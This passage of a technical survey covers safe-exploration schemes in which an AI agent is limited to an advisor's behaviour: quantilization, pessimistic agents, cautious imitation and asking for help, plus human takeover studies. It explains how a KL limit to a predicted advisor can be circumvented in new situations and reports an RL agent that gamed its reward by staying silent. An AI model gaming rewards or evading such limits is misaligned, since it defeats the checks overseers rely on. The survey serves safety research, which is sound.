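The advisor alone has about a 1.2% chance of reaching the doors within 100 rounds. With r = 10, the agent and advisor together have at most a 12% chance of reaching them, and at most a 6% chance of losing everything, because the advisor guesses right half the time. The inequality holds for every event, so the designer doesn't need to know that the doors exist. It also holds however well or badly the advisor chooses at the doors.

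The limit has to apply to the whole course of events. If the agent could make each action up to 1.1 times as likely, a course of 100 rounds could become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. To keep the total increase to a factor of 10, the agent can raise the probabilities by only about 2.3% in every round, or by more in a few important rounds and not at all in the others.

The protection is also temporary. After about 890 rounds, the advisor working alone has a 10% chance of having reached the doors, so a limit of r = 10 no longer excludes anything. The limit helps only over periods in which the advisor alone would probably stay out of trouble.

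### What the limit costs

Jessica Taylor, who raised the reactor objection, proposed quantilization as a way to pursue reward under such a limit. With r = 10, a quantilizer ranks everything the advisor might do by expected reward and draws at random from the best tenth, in proportion to the advisor's probabilities. No option becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the advisor. If the reward leaves out some harm that averages at most 1 when the advisor acts, that harm averages at most 10 when the quantilizer acts.

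The table applies this to whole courses of 100 rounds in the two-door example, with rewards averaged per round. The agent believes the advisor knows the good door. In the last column, this belief is false and the advisor guesses.

| Limit r | Chance of reaching the doors | Reward if the advisor knows the door | Reward if the advisor guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (advisor alone) | 1.2% | 0.602 | 0.599 |
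| 10 | 12% | 0.622 | 0.594 |
| 86 | almost 100% | 0.790 | 0.553 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.984 | 0.504 |

With r = 86, the agent almost always gets to the doors but often arrives late, because the advisor's rare successful walks begin at many different times. Increasing this allowance further, up to 8,000, lets the agent go straight there.

A limit of 10 keeps the loss from a guessing advisor below 0.01, but it also gives up nearly all the gain from an advisor who knows the door. The inequality applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent under a tight limit can't reliably do anything the advisor would almost never manage alone.

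### Counting states instead of courses

Kosoy adapted quantilization to finite Markov decision processes. Instead of comparing whole courses of events, this version compares how much time each policy spends in each state. Let Z_π(s) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s, so that later rounds count for less. The logarithm of the largest ratio between two such distributions is their Rényi divergence of order infinity:

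D∞(Z_π ‖ Z_υ) = ln max Z_π(s) / Z_υ(s),

where the maximum runs over all states that π visits. Kosoy assumes that each state may carry a hidden penalty, and that the advisor's expected penalty is at most 1. The agent maximises its reward minus η times the worst penalty consistent with that assumption. An adversary does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio. The agent's penalty then equals that ratio, so it should maximise

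E[R] − η · exp D∞(Z_π ‖ Z_υ).

Kosoy calls the resulting policy quantilal. In the two-door example with γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the doors spends about 85 times as much discounted time behind them as the advisor does. If the agent believes the advisor knows which door is good, the walk is worthwhile when η is below about 0.0045.

This ratio is much smaller than 8,000 because it doesn't depend on the route the agent took. But it covers only harms that add up state by state, so it would miss a harm that depends on the order of events, such as closing a valve before starting a pump instead of after.

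Kosoy proved that some quantilal policy depends only on the current state if the advisor's policy and the discount are of the usual kind, and gave a method for approximating it in polynomial time. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) replaced the approximation with an exact solution. Both methods solve a planning problem in which the world, the reward function and the advisor's distribution over states are known. A DRL agent has to learn all of these except the reward function.

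Kosoy planned to close that gap by letting the agent learn the advisor's policy as it goes, though this was a research plan and not a theorem. The advisor would no longer have to be sane, and would only need to fall into traps at a low rate. In return, the guarantee would compare the agent with the best quantilal policy instead of the best possible one, and would include a loss proportional to the advisor's own rate of falling into traps. Kosoy later said such a version should also cover gradual corruption, such as values that drift slowly.

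### Leaving danger quickly

*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* has a proof, but its agent keeps the risk low by ending danger quickly and doesn't have to act at the advisor's usual rates. The paper allows the advisor a small rate of error δ in dangerous states. It allows the world's transitions the same rate of error, so a catastrophe can also happen by itself. If the danger lasts τ rounds, the chance that neither kind of error occurs is at least about (1 − 2δ)^τ. With δ = 0.001 and 30 rounds of danger, the risk is at most about 6%.

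In that post's example of the plan with 30 binary digits, the advisor would add the correct next digit only a third of the time, so the agent is 3³⁰ (about 200 trillion) times more likely than the advisor to write the right plan directly. Any reasonable limit r would forbid this, even though it averts the disaster. An advisor who can't handle an emergency needs an agent that acts very differently from how the advisor would.

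Such a departure is acceptable as long as the advisor loses no long-run value once the danger is over. Kosoy notes that the agent could meet this condition by leaving successors in charge and destroying itself, because the advisor's later actions would then no longer matter. But the advisor would understand the new situation no better than before.

### An agent that fears whatever has never happened

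Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, limit new events without comparing probabilities. Their agent works in worlds that may depend on the entire past, so it can't count on ever seeing the same state twice. It holds beliefs about many possible worlds and many possible advisors, and the lists must include the true world and the true advisor. In each round it does the following:

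1. It keeps the most probable worlds until they cover a share β of its beliefs, for example 99%.
2. It finds the policy with the best value in the worst of these worlds. Call this value Y.
3. It draws one world and one model of the advisor at random from its beliefs, and computes the value X of letting that advisor take over there.
4. It delegates if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows the pessimistic policy.

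The main safety theorem concerns any event E that a program of limited complexity can recognise. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w),

the agent never causes E for the first time by an action of its own. Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true world. The number c_E says how plausible the agent initially finds another world, identical to the true one until E happens, in which every later reward is zero.

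Until E happens, both worlds make the same predictions, so no observation can count against the one where E makes the value zero. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering that world, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action, or delegates if every action has a worst-case value of zero. For w = 0.1 and c_E = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.999999.

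The theorem applies even to events that nobody thought to list. It also covers a string of ordinary steps, since "three steps in a row" or "the reactor is finished" is itself an event. If the doors have never been reached, a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't take the third step on its own.

But the theorem makes an exception for actions the advisor chooses. If the agent delegates on the last stretch, the advisor may take the third step. At the doors, opening either one would be new. If the agent still fears both and has no other option, Y is zero, so it delegates and the advisor guesses. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the agent won't cause the event by itself.

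The theorem doesn't require the advisor to be sane. But to conclude that a catastrophe won't happen at all, we have to trust the advisor not to cause it, including when the agent asks for help in an unfamiliar state. Cohen and Hutter raise a related worry about designs in which a human watches and intervenes. The human may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, including one so complicated that they would never stumble into it themselves.

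One of their examples shows that pessimism doesn't keep the agent close to the advisor. The advisor flips a fair coin in each round. Heads gives a reward of 1, and tails gives 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it gets heads more than half the time in the long run. So an observer will eventually become 99% certain that the coin isn't fair, which would rarely happen with the advisor alone.

Together with the safety theorem, this implies that if β is high enough, the advisor rather than the agent very probably makes the flip that first convinces the observer. The agent's earlier choices have brought the record close to the threshold, and an innocent flip by the advisor carries it over.

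The agent's value eventually gets at least as high as the advisor's, and its chance of delegating goes to zero. Neither result shows how long that takes. The agent also needs far too much computation to be practical, except with very simple sets of hypotheses.

### An agent that only imitates

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) remove the reward. Their agent only tries to make events unfold as they would if the advisor acted the whole time. It keeps the most plausible models of the advisor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent delegates with the remaining probability. If one model gives the advisor a 5% chance of going on and a 95% chance of staying, and another gives 20% and 80%, the agent goes on 5% of the time, stays 80% of the time and delegates the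 remaining 15%.

Let θ be the probability of delegating, here 0.15. If the true model is among those the agent considers, the agent's own probability for an action is at most the advisor's, υ(a), and delegation adds θ·υ(a). No action therefore becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as with the advisor alone, which connects this design to the limit r. If θ instead varies by round and its values add up to at most 2 over any course of 100 rounds, no course becomes more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The chance of reaching the doors is then at most about 8.6%.

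Cohen and colleagues assume that the true advisor is on the agent's list of models, with initial weight w, and that neither the world nor the advisor reacts to who chose an action. A designer also sets a number α, well below w, that decides how many models the agent keeps. Under these assumptions they prove the following:

- The true model stays among those the agent considers forever, with probability at least 1 − α/w.
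- The expected sum of θ³ over all rounds is finite, so the agent asks less and less often.
- If an event would be unlikely enough under the advisor alone, it is also unlikely under the agent.

The last result is much weaker than the inequality with r. As an event gets rarer under the advisor, the bound on the agent's chance of causing it shrinks only like a power of a logarithm. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 100 rounds, the bound is below 1 only if the advisor's chance of causing the event is below about 10^(−74,000). It is therefore no use for the doors, which the advisor reaches 1.2% of the time. The bound on delegation is also far too loose to guarantee that the values of θ add up to 2. The paper describes the dependence on α and w as a weakness and leaves open whether better bounds exist.

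The method can do much better than its bounds. In a toy simulation, an employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The agent began with about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, it delegated an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients make a request in about three rounds out of eight, so the agent delegated about 4% of the requests.

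The employee always knew what the clients wanted, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when the advisor doesn't understand the situation. The design doesn't prevent the agent from asking for help in that case. At the doors, the agent delegates to the advisor or imitates the advisor's guess, and both count as perfect imitation. The advisor is protected because the agent rarely goes to the doors. For the same reason, the agent earns no more than the advisor does, about 0.599 per round in the two-door example.

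### Staying close to a prediction of the advisor

In practice nobody can write down the advisor's policy υ, so a designer who wants both reward and closeness has to train a model to predict the advisor and measure closeness to that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this can fail badly in situations the training data didn't cover.

Developers of language models commonly use a limit of this kind. They first train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward while penalising distance from the base model. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln[P_π(h)/P_υ(h)] over the courses of events h that the agent produces. If the agent makes a course of events 8,000 times more likely, the logarithm for that course is ln 8,000 ≈ 9 nats.

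A limit on an average is looser than a limit on every course. If no course may become more than ten times as likely, the chance of reaching the doors is at most 12%. If only the average, the KL divergence, is limited to ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, the chance can rise to about 66%. This limit still excludes anything the advisor would never do, because such an action would make the divergence infinite. A limit on the plain difference between probabilities doesn't exclude such actions. With an allowed difference of 0.1, the agent could raise the probability of any event from zero to 10%.

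The problem arises when we measure the agent's closeness to a prediction of the advisor instead of to the real advisor. Suppose there is a button beside the doors that the advisor would never press. The training data contain no visits to the doors, so a careful predictor can't rule out that the advisor would press it, and gives this a probability of 1%. If the agent then presses the button with certainty, its KL divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the prediction but infinite from the real advisor. Better reasoning by the predictor wouldn't fix this, because a careful predictor should be uncertain about a place it has no data on.

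Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an ideal predictor that considers every computable model of the advisor and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Let E be an event that hasn't happened before. For each model of the advisor, there is another that behaves identically until E and then pursues the agent's reward as well as possible. The second program is longer by Δ bits because it must also describe E, the reward and a search for good plans. As long as E hasn't happened, the evidence fits both models equally well, so the predictor always gives the second at least about 2^(−Δ) times the probability of the first.

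Once E happens, the agent can act as if the second model were true. If Δ is 20 bits, this makes its behaviour about a million times likelier than the predictor expected and uses up about 14 nats of the limit. That amount does not grow, however long the agent continues. The limit is therefore easiest to get around in situations that are new to the predictor, and the agent may only have to wait for one.

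More data helps little. As the record grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes harder to describe, so Δ rises, but in the theory it rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

To see whether real models behave like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation. The base model of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model from 2023, wrote the student's side. The agent received more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent also had to stay close to the same base model's predictions. It could diverge from them by at most 10 or 20 nats in total over a conversation of 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that language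 models process.

The agents learned to stay silent because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and short empty turns left room for many such replies. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few empty turns. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the allowance. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time.

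Another language model compared transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in about 89% of cases, and over the 10-nat agent in about 85%. When the conversation was made longer without raising the total allowance, empty turns stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, although the average distance per token was smaller.

An average allowance of 10 nats corresponds to making something about 22,000 times more likely. The researchers didn't measure human conversations, but they judged it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would have a teacher who keeps silent like this. If they are right, the agent was much further from real teachers than from the model that predicted them.

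The experiment supports part of the argument. It shows an agent using a predictor's tendency to continue a simple pattern, even though the predictor wasn't an ideal reasoner. It doesn't show that the theory is right to assume the best way to earn reward is usually simple, because silence was simple for reasons specific to this reward. The agents also learned to teach badly, not to cause a catastrophe, and the results cover only six of them, because the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

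### Underestimating the advisor on purpose

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary prediction with the cautious imitation from 2021. As long as the true model is among those considered, this imitation never gives an action a higher probability than the real advisor does. Every ratio is then at least as large as it would be against the real advisor, so an agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitation is also within 10 nats of the advisor. In the button example, the advisor never presses the button under one surviving model, so the imitation gives pressing it a probability of zero and the agent can't press it, however many nats it is allowed.

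Sometimes the surviving models disagree so much that no behaviour fits the allowance, and the agent asks for help instead of acting. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitation for a large model. Comparing several trained models might be a start, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, since all the models might miss the same possibility. They also concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system can achieve.

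The repair makes the limit refer to the advisor again, but it doesn't make the advisor better informed. Cohen and colleagues trust the advisor only to avoid the outcomes they want to prevent, and that trust is misplaced at the doors. If the record contains no visits there, the surviving models will probably disagree about what the advisor would do, so the agent asks. The advisor answers with a guess, which the limit allows.

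## What if the agent asks exactly when a situation is new to it?

Cohen and colleagues' agents ask for help when their models of the world or the advisor give them no acceptable way to act. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proposes an agent with a simpler rule. It remembers the states in which it has received help, asks when the current state is far from all of them, and otherwise reuses what it has learned. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut and colleagues, final version 2026) extends this work to Markov decision processes.

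The approach is meant for work where a person is already standing by. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025), an early version of the follow-up, mentions a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and can take over in tricky situations, and a backup driver in a self-driving car.

### Carrying an answer over to a similar state

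The advisor in these papers never acts at random, so write υ(s) for the one action they would take in state s. Let μ(s, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in the present round. The agent never observes μ, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. To reuse answers safely, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. There is a number L such that, for any two states s and s′,

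|μ(s, υ(s)) − μ(s, υ(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the advisor decides in s. The second is the chance if the agent does in s what the advisor would do in s′.

Suppose the states are spots on an X-ray, described by their size, and L is 0.02 per millimetre. The advisor has looked at a 3 mm spot and decided to wait. If the agent also waits with a 3.1 mm spot, it adds at most 0.002 to the risk the advisor would have run. With a 10 mm spot the limit is 0.14, so the agent should ask.

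The assumption requires the advisor's answers to carry over well, but not to be good. If the advisor's own choice for the 3.1 mm spot avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999, the reused answer does so with probability at least 0.997. The assumption also holds if those probabilities are 0.6 and at least 0.598. An advisor who gives the same answer to every question satisfies it perfectly, because the reused answer is always the same as the advisor's own choice. The operator with the rerouted pipes also satisfies it, since he opens valve 3 both before and after the change.

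Having a competent advisor is one way to satisfy the local generalization assumption. Plaut and colleagues show that if the advisor always picks the safest action, and the risk of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance, the assumption holds with 2L in place of L.

The distance between two states has to reflect the differences that matter. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as similar. Plaut and colleagues use this example to argue that a better description of the states would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description or L, but it does need the exact distance to the nearest relevant state in its memory. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

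### Few mistakes, each of them cheap

Local generalization isn't enough, because small risks add up. Suppose each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and the agent can't infer which one from the other sections. With L = 1, the wrong action adds at most a 0.00005 risk of catastrophe in any round. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%, while the advisor's is 100%.

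Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, with no restriction on how the advisor decides. They prove that over a long enough horizon, there is always a world in which the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe and the advisor never would.

The agent therefore starts with a class of possible rules that includes the advisor's. When the agent has two actions to choose from, one version of the algorithm works as follows.

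1. The agent observes the state s. The rules in the class vote on an action, and rules that have agreed with the advisor before carry more weight. The agent draws a proposal a at random in proportion to the votes.
2. It looks through its memory for the nearest state in which the advisor chose a.
3. If that state is more than ε away, or there is none, the agent asks, does what the advisor says, and remembers the state and the answer.
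4. Otherwise it takes a.
5. In a small random share of rounds it also asks in order to update the weights of the rules.

Step 2 compares the current state only with past states in which the advisor chose the action the agent now proposes. Suppose the agent remembers that the advisor waited at 3 mm and operated at 9 mm, and it now sees a 3.1 mm spot. If it proposes to wait, the nearest case is the 3 mm spot, 0.1 mm away, so it goes ahead. If it proposes to operate, the nearest case is the 9 mm spot, 5.9 mm away, so it asks, even though it has seen a very similar spot before.

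The votes keep the number of wrong proposals low, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. If the agent expects at most M wrong proposals, the total added risk is at most L·ε·M. With M = 32, L = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.03. Both parts are necessary. Without local generalization, a single wrong action could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that the agent then fails even with very simple rules.

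### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees hold if the class of rules is simple enough to learn when nothing is at stake. There are two versions of this condition:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension d. This is the number of mistakes that a hostile choice of states can force on the best possible learner, even if the learner hears the right answer after every round. The states may then come in any order.
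- The class has a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of states to which its rules can assign the two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "operate above c millimetres" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them operates on a smaller spot and waits with a larger one. The states must also be σ-smooth, meaning that no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution.

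Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, T the number of rounds, and D the largest distance between any two states the agent meets. The table gives the bounds from *Safe Learning*, leaving out constant factors. In the first version of the condition, the 1/σ term drops out.

| Quantity, in total over T rounds | Grows no faster than |
|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe added by the agent | L·T^(−1/(2n+2))·(d·log T + 1/σ) |
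| Reward lost compared with the advisor | L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d·log T + 1/σ) |
| Requests for help | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d + 1/σ + average of Dⁿ) |

The total added risk goes to zero as the horizon T grows, which is a much stronger guarantee than a falling average risk per round. An agent with an average added risk of 0.001 per round would almost certainly cause a catastrophe over 10,000 rounds. Total lost reward and the number of requests for help grow, but more slowly than T, so both become negligible per round.

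The bounds can take a very long time to become small relative to the number of rounds. For a million rounds and n = 1, the factor T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) is about 32,000, or 3% of all rounds. For n = 10 it is about 53%, and bringing it down to 3% would take 10³³ rounds. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds only barely sublinear when n is large, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

*Avoiding Catastrophe* also gives a bound without hidden constants for the case where states are numbers on a line and the advisor's answer changes at most K − 1 times along it. With K = 2, L = 1, states between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, one setting of the algorithm adds a total risk of at most 0.004 and asks for help at most about 158,000 times.

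The trigger also has some experimental support. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested several ways of deciding when to ask for help in CoinRun, a video game in which agents tend to learn a goal in training that later proves wrong. Asking consistently improved their performance.

### The advisor's own performance is the yardstick

Both papers measure the agent against the advisor, so they need no assumption about how good the advisor's answers are, including in states the agent brought about. They assume only that the answers follow a fixed rule from the known class and carry over to similar states. DRL's theorem, by contrast, requires an advisor who acts safely in every reachable state.

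The two papers differ in where they compare agent and advisor. *Avoiding Catastrophe* compares them on the states the agent meets. Suppose an agent walks straight to the two doors and asks there. (The advisor's rule can be fixed if the state includes a die and a coin that the advisor can see. The die decides when the advisor goes on, and the coin decides which door the advisor chooses.) The walk carries no immediate risk, and at the doors the agent does what the advisor would do. Its added risk is therefore zero, although it has a 50% chance of losing everything.

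*Safe Learning* lets the agent and the advisor start in the same place and run separately. Over 100 rounds, this comparison charges the agent that walks to the doors about 0.095 per round, the difference between the advisor's 0.599 and its own 0.504. Plaut and colleagues divide such a loss into two parts:

- State-based loss is what the agent loses by being in worse states than the advisor would have been in, assuming it acted like the advisor in them.
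- Action-based loss is what it loses by acting differently from the advisor in the states it reaches.

In the two-door example, rewards depend only on the state, so the whole loss is state-based. It measures the harm of leading an advisor into a situation they can't handle.

The algorithm from *Avoiding Catastrophe* keeps this loss small unmodified. It never observes μ, so its guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization, whether or not μ describes a real catastrophe. The proof can therefore let μ(s, a) be the chance that the next state lies in some chosen set. If the set contains only home, the advisor's choice to stay scores 1 and the agent's choice to go on scores 0. An agent that often walked away when the advisor would have stayed would lose more than the guarantee allows.

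So if the total added risk is at most R, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states in any given round differs from the advisor's by at most R. If R is 0.03 and the advisor has a 1.2% chance of having reached the doors after 100 rounds, the agent has at most a 4.2% chance. Like Cohen and colleagues' imitator, the agent therefore seldom leads its advisor anywhere new.

### When the advisor performs badly

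Plaut and colleagues note that a guarantee relative to the advisor becomes trivial if the advisor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero on the states the agent meets. They think every high-stakes application should have an advisor who is almost always safe, and that where no such person exists it may be better not to build the system. They are thus recommending to designers much of what DRL requires of the advisor, though their own theorem does not assume it.

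They add that even if the advisor will eventually fail, the bounds limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe. If the advisor has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a given period, and the bound is small by the end of that period, the agent's chance is also close to 90%.

The agent learns only from what the advisor does, never from results, so it can't detect a bad answer. It stores the answer and reuses it in similar situations. If a stored answer carries a 1% risk of disaster each time and the agent uses it 100 times, the chance of disaster reaches about 63%. An advisor who gave the same answer every time would run the same risk, so the papers' measure doesn't count it against the agent.

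*Safe Learning* lists several limitations, including slow computation, the need for exact distances, and the assumption that the agent sees the whole state. It doesn't list the possibility that the advisor's judgment gets worse in unfamiliar states. Plaut and colleagues want to study agents that have no advisor and might learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as people do after food poisoning.

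### New to the agent, and perhaps to the advisor too

An agent that stays near the advisor's usual path can still encounter something strange. It then asks for help, but a state that is new to the agent is more likely than most to be new to a human as well, because humans seldom see rare events either.

A simple model, which isn't from the papers, shows how much depends on the breadth of the advisor's experience. Suppose a self-driving car has driven for A hours and its backup driver for H hours. Some kinds of event occur about once in 100 hours of driving, and equally many kinds occur about once in 1,000 hours, once in 10,000 hours, and so on. The car and the driver have met these events independently, and the car asks whenever it meets a kind of event for the first time. The share of requests that are also new to the driver is then

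A / (A + H).

| Car's experience | Driver's experience | Requests that are new to both |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 20,000 hours | 5% |
| 20,000 hours | 20,000 hours | 50% |
| 1,000,000 hours, shared by a fleet | 20,000 hours | 98% |

The backup driver is therefore a good advisor for a beginner, because nearly everything the car asks about at first is ordinary traffic that the driver has seen many times. As the car learns, it stops asking about whatever the driver knows best. Between the first row and the last, requests become 1,000 times rarer overall, but requests about events the driver has never met become only about 49 times rarer, so they make up almost all of what remains. A long record of good answers from the early period would be weak evidence of how well the driver will answer these later requests.

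People can often reason their way through situations they have never met, so the model understates how well they can help. It also assumes that drivers can use their experience as soon as the car asks, which is too optimistic. Studies of drivers taking over from the car have tested this assumption.

The surgeon is a better case, at least at first. Surgeons learn from textbooks, colleagues and other people's mistakes as well as from their own patients, so their knowledge extends well beyond the operations they have performed. A patient whose organs are mirrored, with the heart on the right, may be new to the machine, while the surgeon has at least read about the condition. If the machine has copied the surgeon's way of operating, the surgeon also takes over an operation that looks like one of their own. This would not be true if the machine had combined answers from a hundred hospitals, or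 had learned techniques that this surgeon doesn't use.

A designer can also make more human experience available to the agent by sending each request to whoever knows the most about it. With 50 drivers who each have 20,000 hours of experience, the share in the last row of the table falls from 98% to 50%, provided the system can find the right driver in time.

One suggested improvement to the algorithm would increase the tension. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent could ask much less if it started with recorded data instead of an empty memory. The obvious source is a record of the advisor's past work. If the agent measures distance from this record, it will ask about a new state only when nothing similar appears there. Every such request then concerns a situation the advisor has never handled, unless the record leaves out some of their experience.

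## How well do people decide in situations they did not choose?

People who supervise robots, cars, aircraft and software agents already have to act in states that a machine has brought about, and they often do it badly. But a person can fail after a handover for several reasons, and most studies mix them. Suppose a self-driving car runs into a snowstorm and hands control to its driver, who skids. There are three possible causes:

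- Inattention: the driver was watching a film and needed several seconds to see what was going on.
- Lost practice: the driver used to handle snow every winter, but has let the car do it for five years.
- Unfamiliarity: the driver was alert and drives every day, but has never seen snow.

An alarm helps against inattention, and regular practice maintains a skill, but a driver with both may still not know that a car needs far more room to stop on snow. Only unfamiliarity matters here, because the advisor in the formal models is always ready to answer and follows a fixed policy υ, which can't degrade from disuse. A clean test would put alert, practiced people in equally difficult situations that differ only in whether they have met anything similar before. Studies in several fields have come close, but none of those described here isolates unfamiliarity completely.

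### Labelling states the robot reached

A robot can learn a task by copying a person. The designer records what the person does in each state and trains a policy to predict it. But the policy's mistakes take it to states that the recording doesn't cover, where it makes more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the extra loss. Suppose the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε in the states the person visits. Over T steps, its total loss may exceed the person's by up to T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, the loss from failing at every step, even though the policy is right 99% of the time in the states the person visits.

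Their remedy, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), asks the person about the states the robot gets into:

1. The person demonstrates the task, and the robot trains on the recording.
2. The robot tries the task and reaches states of its own.
3. The person says what they would have done in each of those states.
4. The robot adds the answers to its data, trains again on everything, and returns to step 2.

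The guarantee now depends on how well the person could recover from the robot's errors. Let ε be the error rate in the states the robot itself visits, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over right afterwards. The robot then costs at most uTε more than the person. If the person can always recover at little cost, u might be 3, and the bound in the example falls from 100 to 3. If the person can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100. Unlike DRL's definition of a safe action, this analysis measures a mistake by what the advisor could still achieve, so it accounts for a spin that only the advisor can't handle, although it takes the advisor's ability as given.

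In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tried both kinds of teaching with ten Berkeley students who knew robotics. The students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. In the human-centric version, they steered the arm with a game controller in all 60 demonstrations. In the robot-centric version, they steered it for the first 20, then watched 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed and marked with a mouse what it should have done. The robots succeeded about 60% of the time after human-centric teaching and about 40% after robot-centric teaching.

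In the study, the students may have answered badly for two reasons other than having to judge states a robot had reached. One is the way they had to answer. Five of them later steered the arm through five more demonstrations and then tried to mark the same movements with the mouse. The correlation between what they did and what they marked was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. They had just brought about these states themselves, so unfamiliarity can't explain the mismatch. They probably found it hard to say how far the arm should move without seeing the effect.

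The other explanation is that the robot's states are harder to learn from, however good the advice. Laskey and colleagues simulated a point that had to reach a target, with a supervisor programmed to control it well everywhere. The point was four times as heavy in one part of the space. Demonstrations never entered that part, but the learner did, so it tried to fit one simple rule to both regions and never matched the supervisor. In a separate test on 100 small grid worlds with a perfect supervisor, a more flexible learner did equally well whether it was taught by demonstrations or by advice on the states it reached itself.

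The 20-percentage-point gap is therefore weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity. The interface and the learner could account for all of it, though inattention and lost practice are unlikely causes in a two-hour session that kept everyone busy.

Many methods developed since those two papers let a person watch the robot live and take the controls whenever they see fit. The person sees at once what each correction does and no longer has to label every state, but still has to act in situations the robot created. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot in three tasks, for 24 runs in all, and compared their corrections with the choices of a separately trained reference policy. The corrections were further from the best available action than ordinary demonstrations were. People also tended to step in when progress had stalled, not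 directly after a bad move.

This comes closer to the question because live control removes the awkward mouse, but it still doesn't isolate unfamiliarity. People stepped in when the robot was stuck, and a stuck robot may be hard for anyone to free. Some of the shortfall may also come from people and robots using different methods. Both the people and the finished robots succeeded about 70–80% of the time, but the researchers suggest that the two often favoured different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

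Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore had their robot treat a correction as a hint about what might be worth trying, with a bonus that fades as people step in less often. A DRL agent instead treats anything the advisor might do as proof of safety. The robot can treat advice as a hint because it can try the task again after a failure, which an agent facing a trap can't do.

Knowing the robot well doesn't obviously help either. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in early, at clear signs of trouble such as a robot stuck near a wall. Experienced users gave the robot more time to recover and stepped in closer to the point of failure. The study measured when people intervened, not how well they did afterwards, but the longer someone waits, the more the robot's actions have shaped the situation they take over.

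### Drivers who take over from the car

Researchers have studied handovers in driving far more than in robot learning, but they have mostly measured how quickly drivers take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the mean takeover times of 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

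Most of these factors concern attention. Only the last concerns familiarity, specifically with being asked to take over. A driver who has just had one takeover knows what the alarm means, where to put their hands, and that another request may follow. They could learn all that from a takeover prompted by a broken-down car in the lane and still not know how to handle snow.

Takeover time is also an ambiguous measure of ability. If drivers respond faster when the danger is more urgent, then some of the slow drivers could have responded faster but felt no need to. Zhang and colleagues ask for more research on the difference between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation to do so.

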